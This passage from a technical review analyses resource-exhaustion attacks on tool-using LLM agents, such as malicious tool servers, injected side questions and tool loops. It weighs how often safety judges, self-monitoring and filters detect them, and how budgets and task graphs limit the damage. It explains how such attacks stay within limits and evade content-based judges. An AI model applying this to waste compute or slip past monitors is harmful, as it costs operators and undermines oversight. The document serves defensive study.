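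In an earlier version of the study, Zhou and colleagues found that models refused more often as the text required at each step grew longer, saying that the response would be too long. The models could evidently respond to the size of a single step, but they rarely treated it as a sign that the tool was hostile.

The wording of the question probably matters too. A model asked about suspicious behaviour can reasonably answer that it is following a tool's instructions to complete the user's task. The results don't show whether models would have stopped if the prompt had included the session's token count and the usual count for that tool.

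Asking the question in a separate call after every step would also add about as many input tokens as having a judge check every step, even for honest users.

### Safety judges

The two judges were Llama-Guard-3, from Meta, and Qwen-Guard-3, from Alibaba's Qwen team. Both are language models trained to classify text by harmful content, such as violence, sexual material and self-harm. A host passes the judge a conversation and gets back a label. Companies commonly use such models to screen messages to and from a chatbot.

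Zhou and colleagues gave the judges the full record of each session, including tool calls and results, and asked them to label it safe or unsafe. The judges still flagged fewer than 3% of sessions under the main attack, but flagged OverThink and its repeated version at high rates.

The full record did not help because the classifier was trained on examples labelled for harmful content. Under those labels, a session with one harmless lookup and a session with six are both safe, so training does not teach the classifier that the second is worse. A longer record of an attacked session adds more harmless material, and "safe" is still the correct label by that standard.

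This explanation is incomplete, because the judges also often flagged the OverThink sessions, whose unrelated problems are not violent or obscene either. They must have reacted to something other than the wasted computation. An instruction to solve an unrelated problem may have resembled prompt injection, in which text from an outside source tries to take over a model. Zhang and colleagues observe that formal accounts of prompt injection describe an attacker who redirects the agent to a different task, whereas an attack that runs up the bill can leave the task unchanged. The malicious server's attack was of this latter kind, since the agent worked on the user's request throughout.

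If that is the reason, a content judge can catch some resource-consumption attacks by accident, when the text that causes the waste also looks out of place. It would be unwise to rely on this. In this experiment, the judges and the self-monitoring prompt often flagged OverThink sessions, which averaged at most about 15,000 output tokens per query, but missed almost all the sessions that averaged 57,000 or more.

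The length of the attacked sessions may also have made detection harder. Classifiers of this type usually learn from short exchanges between a user and a chatbot, but these sessions were as long as a short novel, and a judge might miss a weak sign of manipulation in so much text. Testing the judges on only the tool's messages, without the long arguments, would help separate the effect of length from the effect of the question.

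### False alarms and sample size

The OverThink sessions show that the judges could flag something with the prompt they were given. However, Zhou and colleagues report detection rates for the attacks without false-positive rates for the honest sessions. A judge that flags 2% of attacked sessions provides a little information if it flags almost no honest ones, because each alarm then deserves attention, but it provides none if it also flags 2% of honest sessions.

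If an operator runs 10,000 sessions a day and 100 are under attack, a judge with a 3% detection rate would catch three of the attacks. With a 1% false-positive rate, it would also flag 99 honest sessions, so staff would have to examine about 34 alarms for each attack caught.

If false alarms are very rare, even a weak detector might eventually expose a malicious tool, because the same server takes part in many sessions. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in 100 attacked sessions is 95% at a detection rate of 3%, and 26% at a rate of 0.3%. Detection rates in the experiment were usually near zero, so the lower figure may be more realistic. Sessions that contain nearly the same malicious text are also unlikely to be fully independent.

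If each query produced one session per model, a detection rate below 3% means at most 7 of the 261 ToolBench sessions or 6 of the 203 BFCL sessions were flagged, so the true rate for this attack is unlikely to be above about 6%. Detection rates for other attacks are more uncertain, because all 464 queries met the same basic design, in which a server delays its result and requires long arguments.

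### The size of each step

Perplexity filters, self-monitoring and safety judges all missed the attack, even though simpler measurements clearly separated it from ordinary use. The main attack used about six tool calls, which works out to an average of 9,500 to 15,000 output tokens per call. An entire ordinary session averaged at most 1,298 tokens.

By this measure, the attack only loosely fits the definition of a gradual attack. It lasted several steps, and the content of each looked normal, but each step was unusually long for these tools. A host that limited the arguments of a simple lookup to 2,000 tokens would have stopped the average attacked step. The three safeguards that failed check wording and content, so their failure does not show that every per-step safeguard would have failed.

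Such a limit would need to differ between tools. A programming agent may legitimately write a whole file into the arguments of one call, which can take 10,000 tokens or more, but a weather service doesn't need an argument that long. An attacker could still make more, shorter calls, but 30 calls to a tool that normally needs one are easy to count.

The choice of tasks makes the gap between honest and attacked sessions unusually wide here. Each request needed one tool, and the placeholder results contained no long documents, failed connections or incomplete data. Real agents encounter all of these, so honest sessions can run to tens of thousands of tokens. A length limit that works perfectly on these tasks might stop much legitimate work elsewhere. The tasks affect the other safeguards less predictably. In a long research session, a few extra calls would be harder for a judge to detect, but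 a tool that repeatedly delayed its result might stand out beside several that responded promptly.

### Newer models and other checks

The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025. Developers have since released much more capable ones, but these will not necessarily be better at self-monitoring. A stronger model might recognize that a simple lookup should not need thousands of tokens of argument, but it might also follow a tool's instructions more faithfully, which the attack depends on. For example, Llama 3.3 had the best success rate with honest servers on both tests and also the best under attack, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the latter to its strong instruction-following. Zhang and colleagues cite a wider benchmark of attacks through MCP in which models that were better at using tools were sometimes less robust.

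The same uncertainty applies to judges. Zhou and colleagues did not test a judge instructed to look for waste, so their results should not count as evidence against one. For tasks this simple, a current general-purpose model would need little outside knowledge to detect that the calls were far too long.

Operators can also inspect a tool before any agent uses it. In a small test in *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), source-code review caught every tool from two other amplification attacks but missed the tools the researchers had built themselves. The malicious servers in *Beyond Max Tokens* kept their function names and final results and changed only readable text, so a reviewer would have to consider both whether the code works as described and what the messages lead an agent to do.

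## Detection results for other attacks that leave the answer correct

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, safety judges and self-monitoring flagged fewer than 3% of sessions under the main attack. Other studies of similar attacks neither confirm nor contradict that figure, because most tested no detector. The clearest comparison comes from a study of an attack called LeechHijack, where the researchers measured both detection and false alarms. Its judge caught a far larger share of attacked sessions, but the attack was easier to recognize, and the judge also flagged most honest sessions when it checked for waste.

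### A judge told to look for waste

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LeechHijack*, studied a tool that does its job but also gives the agent an unrelated question from the attacker, which the agent answers at the user's expense before it finishes the user's task. They tested the attack on DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The user's tasks came from GAIA, a set of questions that need web searches and several steps of work, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

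The attack is small compared with Zhou and colleagues'. On average, one injected question used 18.62% as many tokens as an honest request. The net increase varied because the attack also changed the steps the agent took on the user's task. Across the four models in one agent framework, average token use rose by about 3% on GAIA and 24% on GPQA, but it fell for Qwen and Gemini on GAIA. A monitor that tracked session totals would have had little to detect in any one session.

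Two programs that scan tools for security problems did not help. One reported the same 13 problems in the honest and malicious versions. The other gave a single warning, triggered by the mathematical symbols in a calculator's description.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then gave the full history of each finished session to a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, to judge. When asked whether the log showed a backdoor attack, meaning a hidden malicious function in a tool, the model flagged 60.73% of attacked sessions and 4.90% of honest ones. When asked whether the agent had strayed from the user's request and used more resources than necessary, it flagged 99.78% of attacked sessions and 80.88% of honest ones.

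If 100 of an operator's 10,000 daily sessions are under attack, the backdoor question would catch about 61 attacks and raise 485 false alarms. The waste question would catch nearly all 100 but raise about 8,000 false alarms. The study's summary measure, the average F1 score, doesn't show this difference because it is 0.71 for both questions. F1 depends on the mix of sessions, and honest sessions are much more common in real use than in a test set with similar numbers of honest and attacked sessions.

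The judge may have answered the waste question correctly. Honest agents also repeat searches, open the wrong pages and call tools they turn out not to need, so a session can contain real waste without an attack. The prompt also required a yes or no answer and gave no figure for the task's normal resource use, so the operator had no threshold to adjust. A judge that estimated the amount of waste or compared the session with similar ones might do better, but this experiment did not include one.

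Results for the backdoor question varied widely between agents. In OpenManus, a framework for running a single agent workflow, the judge detected 96.08% of attacked sessions with Qwen and 68.63% with Gemini. In OWL, where several agents work together, it detected 38.61% with Qwen and 39.60% with Gemini. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the more complicated history hid the signs of the attack. The percentages are consistent with about 100 sessions per group, enough to establish the gap between the frameworks but too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of zero from one of 3%.

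Even the weaker results could help an operator decide whether to trust a tool. Suppose the operator reviews 20 sessions that used the same tool and investigates the tool if the judge flags at least five. For Qwen in OWL, the judge flagged 38.61% of attacked sessions and 8.82% of honest ones. At those rates, this rule would catch about 93% of malicious tools and wrongly flag about 3% of honest ones. The calculation assumes that the sessions are independent and that a malicious tool attacks in all of them, so a tool that attacked only occasionally would be harder to catch.

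Grouping sessions by tool makes sense because attacks may be concentrated in the sessions that use one popular tool. In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote tool descriptions to attract an agent's attention, and the agent GLM-4.6 called the malicious tool 93.6% of the time on average across four kinds of attack. The resource-wasting attack raised token use to 32.4 times the honest baseline. An operator with few attacks overall could therefore have one tool that attacks nearly every session where it is available.

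The 60.73% detection rate probably doesn't apply to attacks that stay on the user's task. LeechHijack, like OverThink, adds a question unrelated to the request, and the judges in Zhou and colleagues' experiment often flagged OverThink too. The audit takes place after the session, so it can help an operator remove a tool but cannot recover the tokens already used.

### Claims of stealth without a detector

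Two other studies describe their attacks as hard to notice but tested no detector.

In *Sponge Tool Attack*, Li and Wang (2026) rewrote the user's request so that the agent took a longer route to the same goal. They tested the attack on 1,775 examples from 13 datasets, with six models and 12 tools. With a limit of 15 tool calls per agent, the attack added an average of 1.0 to 3.3 calls, depending on the model. They counted tool calls rather than tokens, so the effect on the bill is unclear.

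The evidence of stealth is that the rewritten request stays close in meaning to the original. Comparing the two helps check that the task has not changed, but a host can't do this because it receives only the rewritten version. The attacker here is the person who submits the request, possibly a customer of a service that pays for the agent's work. Honest users also ask agents to work step by step and check their results, so even a good judge may not be able to detect the attack from the wording alone.

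Li and Wang's data allow a rough estimate of how well a host could detect attacks by raising an alarm whenever a session reaches the 15-call limit. Under attack, the share of sessions that reached the limit rose by from 3.8 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B to 26.5 points for Qwen2-VL-7B. This increase equals the alarm's detection rate minus its false-positive rate, so the alarm would be nearly useless with Gemma and weak with Qwen. With a 40-call limit, the increases were slightly smaller, at 2.4 to 24.2 points.

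Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, placed 14 malicious tools among an agent's ordinary ones. The tools send the agent from one to another and back again, each time for a plausible reason such as checking its work. A general-purpose agent with 100 ordinary tools, answering questions in mathematics, science and programming, used up to 14.6 times as many total tokens as on the same tasks without the malicious tools. The coding assistant Qwen-Code, working on seven programming problems with 44 ordinary tools, used between 5.5 and 142.4 times as many.

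Lee and colleagues tried only one safeguard, NoWait, which stops a model from writing words such as "wait" and "alternatively" that often begin another round of reasoning. NoWait is meant to shorten the reasoning and doesn't flag attacks, so it has no detection rate. With NoWait on, the malicious tools still raised token use up to 15.4-fold. Lee and colleagues explain that NoWait acts on the text within each step, while the attack adds more steps.

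A host could look for loops by counting how often an agent returns to the same tool, but agents that are not under attack also reuse tools. A programming agent, for example, runs its tests, edits the code and runs the tests again. Some ordinary tools resemble malicious ones, such as "think_about_whether_you_are_done" in the Qwen-Code experiment. Calls to ordinary tools can also break up the pattern of repeated calls. In most combinations of model and dataset, the malicious tools caused at least as much amplification when mixed with ordinary tools as they did alone, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the ordinary calls made the repetition less regular.

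A subtle loop detector may be unnecessary for the attacks that use the most tokens. On the programming problems, the attack raised MiniMax-M2's average token use from 45,900 to 6.5 million, an increase that a host familiar with normal usage would almost certainly notice.

A tool that reports accurately can also cause repeated calls. Yu and colleagues built a status tool that reports on updates running in the background, and the agent kept checking while the updates continued. In one example, the agent made 42 calls instead of 5, 38 of them status checks. The results passed all four of the task's checks. There were only two runs in each condition, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often. This is hard to detect for a judge that looks for false or malicious statements, because the tool's reports are accurate.

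### How often the answer stays correct

Whether these attacks are hard to notice also depends on how many right answers survive, and the studies differ widely on this.

Li and Wang report the smallest effect on accuracy, a change of between −2.6 and +0.9 percentage points across four agent frameworks and two models. However, the agents were right only 41% to 53% of the time before the attack, so many of the sessions ended in a wrong answer and were not task-correct failures.

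In Lee and colleagues' study, the attack's effect on accuracy depended on the task. On GPQA, most models kept 90% to 102% of their normal accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens, so an operator watching only accuracy would probably not notice the attack. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, three models fell to 3% to 9% accuracy, and on a mathematics competition three models lost 33 to 37 points. Checking the final answer would catch many of those sessions.

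The 142-fold figure also includes sessions that produced no answer. Lee and colleagues chose seven programming problems that every model could solve with a standard installation, but under attack several runs used up their computing budget without producing an answer, including some of the runs that used the most tokens. GLM-4.6 used 971 times its normal number of tokens on one problem, which accounts for about half of all the tokens it used under attack. The 142-fold figure is good evidence of how much an attacker can waste, but weak evidence of how much an attacker can waste while leaving the answer correct.

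The accuracy results for LeechHijack are inconsistent. The paper's text reports the largest loss, 8%, for Gemini and improvements for Qwen and GPT-4o, but its results table shows Gemini improving in six of seven categories and GPT-4o getting worse in five. With DeepSeek in a third framework, Pydantic-AI, accuracy fell by 7 to 25 points in six of seven categories. The average effect may be small, but some users would have received noticeably more wrong answers.

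### A filter for single long responses

When an attack targets a single response, all the evidence is in one text. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who sends a language-model service short prompts that cause extremely long responses. The attacker wants to slow the service for everyone else, so there is no user's task or correct answer to preserve. The attack succeeded to varying degrees on eight models, often producing responses of more than 4,000 tokens.

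Li and colleagues tested a filter that stops a response when the same four-token sequences recur too often. The service ran a 70-billion-parameter model and received ten malicious prompts per minute. The service still collapsed after several tens of prompts with the filter on. They explain that the responses repeated ideas in varied wording, which a filter for exact repetition cannot easily recognize. The filter also slowed the service from the start because it had to inspect every response.

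They call the filter ineffective because the service collapsed, but the collapse does not establish a low detection rate. A filter that stopped half of the malicious prompts would still let five per minute through, and in a separate test on a larger server, five per minute significantly degraded the service. An operator trying to find the responsible accounts might still find such a filter very useful.

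A different defence worked without identifying the attack. The server gave each request a fixed number of tokens and then moved it to the back of the queue, so no response could occupy the hardware for long. This kept the service running when one user attacked it, but it slowed legitimate requests that needed long answers. Li and colleagues expect it to be less effective against several attackers at once.

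### Comparing the rates

The table puts these results beside Zhou and colleagues'. The changes in task success are in percentage points.

| Attack and study | Added cost and baseline | Change in task success | Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious tool server, Zhou and colleagues | 66 to 658 times the output tokens of the same request on an honest server | −8.6 and −9.6 on average in two tests | Self-monitoring and two safety judges | Under 3% | Not reported |
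| LeechHijack, Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 18.62% of an honest request's tokens per injected question | −25 to +17, depending on agent and task | Judge looking for a backdoor | 60.73% | 4.90% |
| LeechHijack, Zhang, Wang and colleagues | As above | As above | Judge looking for waste | 99.78% | 80.88% |
| Sponge Tool Attack, Li and Wang | 1.0 to 3.3 more tool calls than the original request, with a 15-call limit | −2.6 to +0.9 | None | None | None |
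| Overthinking loops, Lee and colleagues | Up to 142.4 times the total tokens of the same task without malicious tools | Small on most GPQA tests, large losses in mathematics and programming | None | None | None |
| ThinkTrap, Li and colleagues | Often over 4,000 output tokens from a short prompt | No user's task | Repetition filter | Judged by service slowdown | Judged by service slowdown |

An average of these detection rates would be meaningless. Zhou and colleagues' safety judges checked for harmful content, while the LeechHijack judge checked for a backdoor or for waste, so the same session could correctly receive different labels. The attacks also differ greatly in strength, and how easy each one is to detect depends on what the detector measures. A simple check on output length would easily separate Zhou and colleagues' attacked sessions from their unattacked ones but would probably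 miss most LeechHijack sessions. Judges that read the content did better on LeechHijack.

The LeechHijack judge gave one label to each session, while the ThinkTrap filter checked each response as the model wrote it. This difference affects how to interpret a false-positive rate. An operator with staff to review alarms might tolerate a rate of 5% per session. At 5% per step, a detector would flag about 64% of honest 20-step sessions if its errors were independent.

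The baselines are also hard to combine. The overhead figure for LeechHijack covers one injected question, but a session can contain several. Lee and colleagues count input and output tokens, Zhou and colleagues count only output tokens, and Li and Wang count tool calls regardless of length.

### Failed detectors and missing tests

Some of these results are real failures. The tool scanners were meant to find malicious tools but could not tell them from benign ones. The judge looking for a backdoor missed about 60% of the attacked sessions in OWL, even though it had the full history and was asked a relevant question. The judge looking for waste caught the attacks but could not tell them from ordinary inefficiency.

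The safety judges in Zhou and colleagues' experiment are weaker evidence because they were trained for another purpose. There are no detector results for the Sponge Tool Attack or the overthinking loops, so the studies of these attacks are not evidence that detectors miss them. Lee and colleagues recommend vetting tools, monitoring the cost of whole sessions and limiting how deeply tool calls can nest, but leave comparing these defences to future work.

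A more useful experiment would give the same judge honest and attacked sessions from several attacks, including some that stay within the user's task. Testing the judge with and without data on the usual resource use of similar sessions would show whether it misses waste because it can't recognize it or only because it doesn't know how much use is normal. Judges have also improved since the LeechHijack experiment, which used a model from 2025.

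Newer work has also begun to measure how defences affect honest users. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tests a modified agent against three resource-exhaustion attacks and compares it with the original agent on honest tasks. With Qwen, both agents completed 76% of the honest tasks, although the modified agent's success rate was 10 percentage points higher on airline tasks and 5 lower on retail tasks. The defence raised token use by only 0.2% with Qwen and reduced it by 1.4% with DeepSeek. These results are encouraging, but they are not false-positive rates, because a defence can interfere with an honest session without making it fail.

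## Trials of fixed limits and progress-tied budgets

A fixed limit caps the loss from an undetected attack, but it also ends any legitimate session that reaches it. A useful trial therefore measures both how much an attacker can still consume and how many legitimate tasks the limit interrupts. Of the three main studies of such limits, only *Bounded Autonomy* measured both on the same tasks.

### Enforcing a limit exactly

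The simplest host totals the cost after each model call and stops the session once the total passes the limit, so the last call can push the total over. Zhang and colleagues used this rule with a $0.10 limit, and the median session cost $0.1037. The excess was small because each call was cheap. With a more expensive model, one call with a long output could cost more than the rest of the session.

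A host can avoid this by reserving the highest possible cost before it makes the call. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a study of agents that overspent, describes a system in which the host estimates an upper bound on the cost, multiplies it by a safety margin and deducts the result from the budget. If the budget is too small, the host refuses the call before sending anything to the provider. If the call succeeds, the host refunds the unused part of the reservation. If the call fails, the host refunds nothing. For some providers, the estimate uses the text's length in bytes instead of a token count, which is cautious because a token normally covers at least one byte.

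The guarantee depends on the provider never charging for more output tokens than the request allows, and on the host recording at least the full charge. If the host didn't count some category of tokens, such as hidden reasoning, the session could exceed its limit without the host's records showing it.

Reservation also makes small budgets harder to use. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a call with 10,000 uncached input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 10 cents. If the request allows up to 16,384 output tokens, the host has to reserve about 74 cents. A session with 50 cents left would stop, even though it could probably afford several more calls. The host can allow less output per call, but that may cut off a long answer the user needs.

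A dollar limit also allows different numbers of tokens on different models. Ten cents buys about 667,000 uncached input tokens from Mistral Small 4, at the $0.15 per million that Zhang and colleagues list, but only 12,500 from Claude Fable 5.2. They advise operators to derive their own limits instead of copying the experimental ones. They also recommend that the provider set a limit for the account, the company for each workflow, and the user for a single task. The tightest limit applies, and nobody can raise a limit set at a higher level.

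### Token caps and call limits under attack

Zhou and colleagues tested token caps and tool-call limits against the malicious tool server that had evaded their filters and judges. They set each kind of limit at several levels and measured how often the attack still succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if the agent made repeated, long tool calls and still gave the right answer.

Attack success remained high for most models, even under tight limits. Zhou and colleagues explain that the attack adapts to the limit and uses as much of the allowance as it can. The malicious server sets how many calls the agent must make before receiving the result, so it can lower that number to fit the limit.

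This result is weaker evidence against limits than it may seem, because the success rate shows whether an attack of this kind took place, not how much it cost. A cap of 5,000 output tokens per session, almost four times the highest ordinary average in the experiment, would lower Llama 3.3's amplification factor on ToolBench from 315 to at most 19, measured against the same queries on honest servers. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, the output would cost at most $0.20 instead of $3.27. The attack could succeed in every session under this cap and still do only a small fraction of the damage. Zhou and colleagues accordingly describe the limits as throttles.

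A call limit restricts token use much less if each call can be long. At the experiment's maximum of 16,384 tokens per call, a limit of three calls would still allow 49,152 output tokens, 189 times Llama's ordinary use. To cap total token use, the operator has to limit both the number of calls and the length of each one.

Limits also force an attacker who doesn't know them to choose between wasting fewer resources and risking exposure of the tool. If the server requires more calls than the host allows, it never returns the result, and the user gets no answer. The attack is then an ordinary denial of service, which someone is likely to notice.

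Zhou and colleagues do not report how many legitimate sessions each limit would have stopped. The number was probably small on their short, single-tool tasks, but longer tasks are a harder test of the limits.

### Long tasks under a turn limit

Zhang and colleagues tested a limit on consecutive tool turns, where a turn is one model call that requests one or more tools. Their strict, moderate and relaxed settings allowed 3, 5 and 10 turns in a row. They applied the moderate setting to 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, three runs each of 20 task designs. The limit stopped all 60 at the sixth turn.

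The result was inevitable, because a task that needs at least eight tool turns in a row cannot finish in five. It is still a useful warning, because the same limit would seem harmless on short test tasks. The relaxed setting would presumably have stopped the workflows with 11 or 12 steps.

Call limits are poor at separating attacks from legitimate work because an attack can use fewer calls. Zhou and colleagues' main attack used about six tool calls, fewer than any of the 60 legitimate workflows, so a limit that lets a 12-step task finish would let that attack finish too.

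Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule so that the turn limit depended on how fast the model's input was growing. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, but they had used the same workflows to design it, so this isn't independent evidence that it would let other long tasks finish. Once the turn limit no longer stopped any workflows, their separate $0.10 spending limit stopped seven, at a median of 13 turns. When they removed the spending limit, all 60 finished.

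### How a ten-cent limit behaved

The $0.10 limit had looked safe on shorter sessions. Zhang and colleagues computed the cost of 69 attacked sessions and nine honest ones from the providers' list prices. The attacked sessions cost up to $3.40, and the most expensive honest session cost $0.025. The limit would have flagged 51 of the attacked sessions (74%) and none of the honest ones.

Nine honest sessions are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. With a true rate of 28%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in nine sessions. These sessions are also weak evidence about longer tasks, which use more resources for legitimate reasons.

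The detection rate depended heavily on the attack. The limit was exceeded in 26 of 30 sessions for the two attacks that sent the agent a lot of text from the beginning, but in only 5 of 14 for an attack that adjusted to the agent's behaviour. A spending limit works best as a detector against attackers who don't try to keep spending low.

### Releasing money after verified progress

Zhang and colleagues compared a progress-tied budget with a fixed one on 24 legitimate workflows in six categories. They switched off their other safeguards and ran each workflow once under each policy with Mistral Small 4, 48 sessions in total.

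The fixed budget was $0.10 throughout. The progress-tied budget began at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 once the host had verified seven of the task's ten milestones, then to $0.16 once it had verified all ten. Claims by the model or a tool that a milestone was complete did not count. To succeed, a session had to reach every milestone and give an answer that matched the expected data exactly.

| | Fixed budget | Progress-tied budget |
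|---|---|---|
| Maximum allowance | $0.10 | $0.16 |
| Successful workflows | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the budget before completion | 9 | 0 |
| Tool failures | 2 | 2 |
| Mean cost per session | $0.0992 | $0.1126 |
| Cost per successful workflow | $0.18 | $0.12 |

The last row shows the total cost of all 24 sessions divided by the number of successes. Sessions under the progress-tied policy cost 14% more on average, but the cost per finished task was about a third lower, because an interrupted session costs nearly as much as a complete one and produces nothing.

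The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues could compare the outcomes of both sessions in 21 of the pairs. The policies gave different results in nine of these, and the progress-tied budget did better in all nine. If the policies were equally good, one of them would do better in all nine only 0.4% of the time.

The reason the progress-tied budget did better is less clear, because it could also spend up to 60% more. Zhang and colleagues did not try a fixed $0.16 budget, but their results suggest that it would have done just as well on these tasks. The progress-tied budget interrupted none of its 24 sessions, so none needed more than $0.16, and a fixed limit of that size would have let the same 22 succeed. In an honest session, the milestones can only delay access to money that a fixed $0.16 budget would have provided from the start.

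Milestones should reduce spending during an attack, since a session that makes little progress stops at $0.10 instead of $0.16. The trial did not measure this because all 24 workflows were legitimate. An attacker could also add waste while letting the task advance normally. The host would then verify each milestone and release the full $0.16, part of which would pay for the attack.

The size of the gap also depended on which policy ran first, and each did so in half of the pairs. With the fixed budget, only 4 of 12 workflows succeeded when it ran first, but 9 of 12 did when it ran second. With the progress-tied budget, 11 of 12 succeeded either way. The fixed budget had run first in eight of the nine pairs that favoured the progress-tied budget. The likely reason is prompt caching, because Mistral charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text, so ten cents bought more in the second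 session. Under a dollar limit, the same task might therefore succeed in a busy hour and fail in a quiet one, when the cache has expired.

The fixed limit was also close to the actual cost of the tasks, which had a median of $0.1143 per session under the progress-tied policy. Zhang and colleagues had used cost measurements from two earlier, invalid versions of the trial to decide how much data to include. A slightly higher fixed limit might have avoided many of the interruptions. The 13 successes are therefore weak evidence about fixed budgets in general, but they do show that a limit set just below the cost of ordinary work can interrupt many ordinary tasks.

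The gap was smaller on another 12 workflows, run on a service from Cerebras. Nine finished under the progress-tied policy, which interrupted none. Of the other three, one had an infrastructure failure and the model left two unfinished. Zhang and colleagues then applied a fixed $0.10 limit to the recorded actions from the same sessions. It would have allowed seven completions and stopped two workflows early. Because the agent's actions were the same in both cases, the difference comes from the budget alone. A fixed $0.16 limit would again have matched the progress-tied result.

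### A separate budget for each part of a task

Chen, Lyu and colleagues extended the idea of verified progress in *Bounded Autonomy*. Their system divides a task into parts before the agent starts and gives each part its own budget. It works in five steps.

**1. The host fixes the task graph.** A task graph shows the parts of a task, called nodes, and which nodes must come before others. For a flight change, the nodes might be finding the booking, changing the flight and charging the fare difference. Each node lists the tools the agent may use. The agent can plan freely within a node, but it cannot add nodes or change their order, so a malicious tool can't create extra work that comes with its own budget.

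**2. The host verifies completion.** When the agent finishes a node, the host checks the business's records, such as the booking database. If the required change is there, the host issues a certificate that unlocks the next node. The check follows fixed rules and needs no model call. The agent has no access to the rules, and neither its statements nor tool output can produce a certificate. The host then replaces the conversation with a short summary of the confirmed facts and the remaining work, so most of the text that a tool inserted in one node does not carry over to the next.

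**3. Each node receives one budget.** The host sets the budget from runs without attacks. Retries, restarts and new plans do not renew it.

**4. The host reserves tokens before every model call.** It counts the input tokens, adds the most output the call could produce, and refuses the call if the node's budget can't cover the sum. After the call, it records the actual use and returns the unused tokens to the budget. The host also looks for identical calls, repeated errors, and loops that change nothing in the business's records, and suspends the node when any of these reaches a preset threshold.

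**5. An interrupted node may get a limited chance to recover.** The host reserves 10% of the session's total allowance for recovery and permits at most three attempts. All nodes share this reserve, and nothing refills it. For each attempt, the host builds a new conversation from verified records and leaves out any results it has withheld as suspicious.

The tokens spent, those reserved for calls in progress and those still available always add up to the session's total allowance, H. If the provider respects the output limit and reports usage correctly, the session cannot use more than H. Chen and colleagues chose H separately for each model and type of task but do not give the values, so readers know that the loss is capped but not at what level.

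### How the node budgets are set

A node needs enough credit to cover its actual use and the reservation for its next call. If call j uses cⱼ tokens and the host must reserve qⱼ tokens for it, the credit that a node with m calls needs is

Y = max over j from 1 to m of (c₁ + … + cⱼ₋₁ + qⱼ)

Suppose a node makes three calls with inputs of 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the model writes 500 tokens each time. The node uses 19,500 tokens in all. If every call may produce up to 16,000 output tokens, the host has to reserve 24,000 tokens for the third call. The first two calls have already used 11,000, so the node needs 35,000 tokens of credit, almost twice what it will use.

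In this example, the budget limits extra calls more tightly than long outputs. An attacker could use some of this spare credit by making the third call write 16,000 tokens instead of 500, but could not add a fourth ordinary call, because too little credit remains after the third for another reservation.

To turn such figures into a budget, Chen and colleagues take the largest credit that any node needed in each training task. They find the level that 95% of the tasks stay within, then adjust it according to how far it missed on held-out tasks. Each node receives the larger of this level and the reservation for its first call, plus 2%.

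All nodes in the same type of task start from the same reference figure, which reflects the most demanding nodes. A simple lookup may therefore get a budget meant for a long series of calls, and a gradual attack could use the excess. Separate figures for different kinds of node would leave less room for waste, but the operator would need more training data.

The paper leaves some questions about this calibration open. The adjustment formula requires at least 19 training tasks, but one of the five task types, a small artificial one called mock, had only three. The formula also assigns an infinite score to any training task that the agent does not complete. For the banking tasks, it would give no usable budget if the agent left more than one of the 58 training tasks incomplete, yet the agents succeeded on only 45% to 50% of the banking test tasks. Chen and colleagues may have repeated the training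 runs or judged completion differently in them, but they do not explain the discrepancy.

### Results on customer-service tasks

Chen and colleagues evaluated the system on τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks. They used 354 tasks for training, 88 for choosing settings and 127 for the final test. The comparison agent had the same task graph, tools and model but no certificates, budgets or recovery pool, so the difference between the two agents reflects these safeguards rather than the benefit of having a plan.

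The trials covered three attacks, each at four levels. The first inserted a 128 KiB block (about 131,000 bytes) into the agent's context up to four times. The second added as much as 512 KiB of repetitive text to a single tool result. The third made up to four tool calls return false timeout errors. The table shows average tokens per task without an attack and at the highest level of each attack. A negative change in success means the agent with budgets completed fewer tasks.

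| Model and condition | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Change in tokens | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | +0.2% | 0 points |
| Qwen, oversized output | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −76.9% | −3 points |
| Qwen, persistent context | 274,700 | 212,800 | −22.5% | −14 points |
| Qwen, induced errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | −5.1% | +5 points |
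| DeepSeek, no attack | 139,300 | 137,400 | −1.4% | +3 points |
| DeepSeek, oversized output | about 720,000 | about 186,000 | −74% | Lower |
| DeepSeek, persistent context | about 221,000 | about 189,000 | −14% | Lower |
| DeepSeek, induced errors | about 180,000 | about 165,000 | −8% | Lower |

With Qwen, the agent with budgets used 15% to 18% more tokens at the highest level of each attack than it did when not under attack. The reductions differ so much mainly because the attacks affected the agent without budgets so differently. Oversized outputs raised that agent's token use about fivefold, but induced errors raised it by only 22%, which left little for the budgets to reduce.

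The savings with oversized outputs are large and similar for both models. They probably arise because a huge tool result makes the next input so long that its reservation exceeds the node's budget. The host would then refuse the call before the model processes the text, and start again with a clean conversation. Qwen's token use stayed between 201,400 and 219,300 as the inserted text grew from 64 to 512 KiB.

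A much simpler safeguard, limiting the size of tool results, might have achieved part of this. The system includes such a limit, but Chen and colleagues did not test it on its own, so the experiment can't show how much the task graph and certificates add. An operator who cut every result to a reasonable length might avoid most of the resource use caused by a 512 KiB response without them.

The safeguards also increased token use on some honest users' tasks, which the overall averages don't show. Without an attack, token use rose on telecom tasks by 9.1% with Qwen and 4.6% with DeepSeek, but fell on banking tasks by 20.0% and 5.4%, respectively.

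### Fewer tokens and fewer finished tasks

The results for persistent context show why token savings can mislead. At the highest level, Qwen completed 43% of the tasks with budgets and 57% without them, a loss of about 18 of the 127 tasks if each task ran once. Budgets reduced average token use, but dividing that average by the success rate gives about 495,000 tokens per completed task with budgets and 482,000 without.

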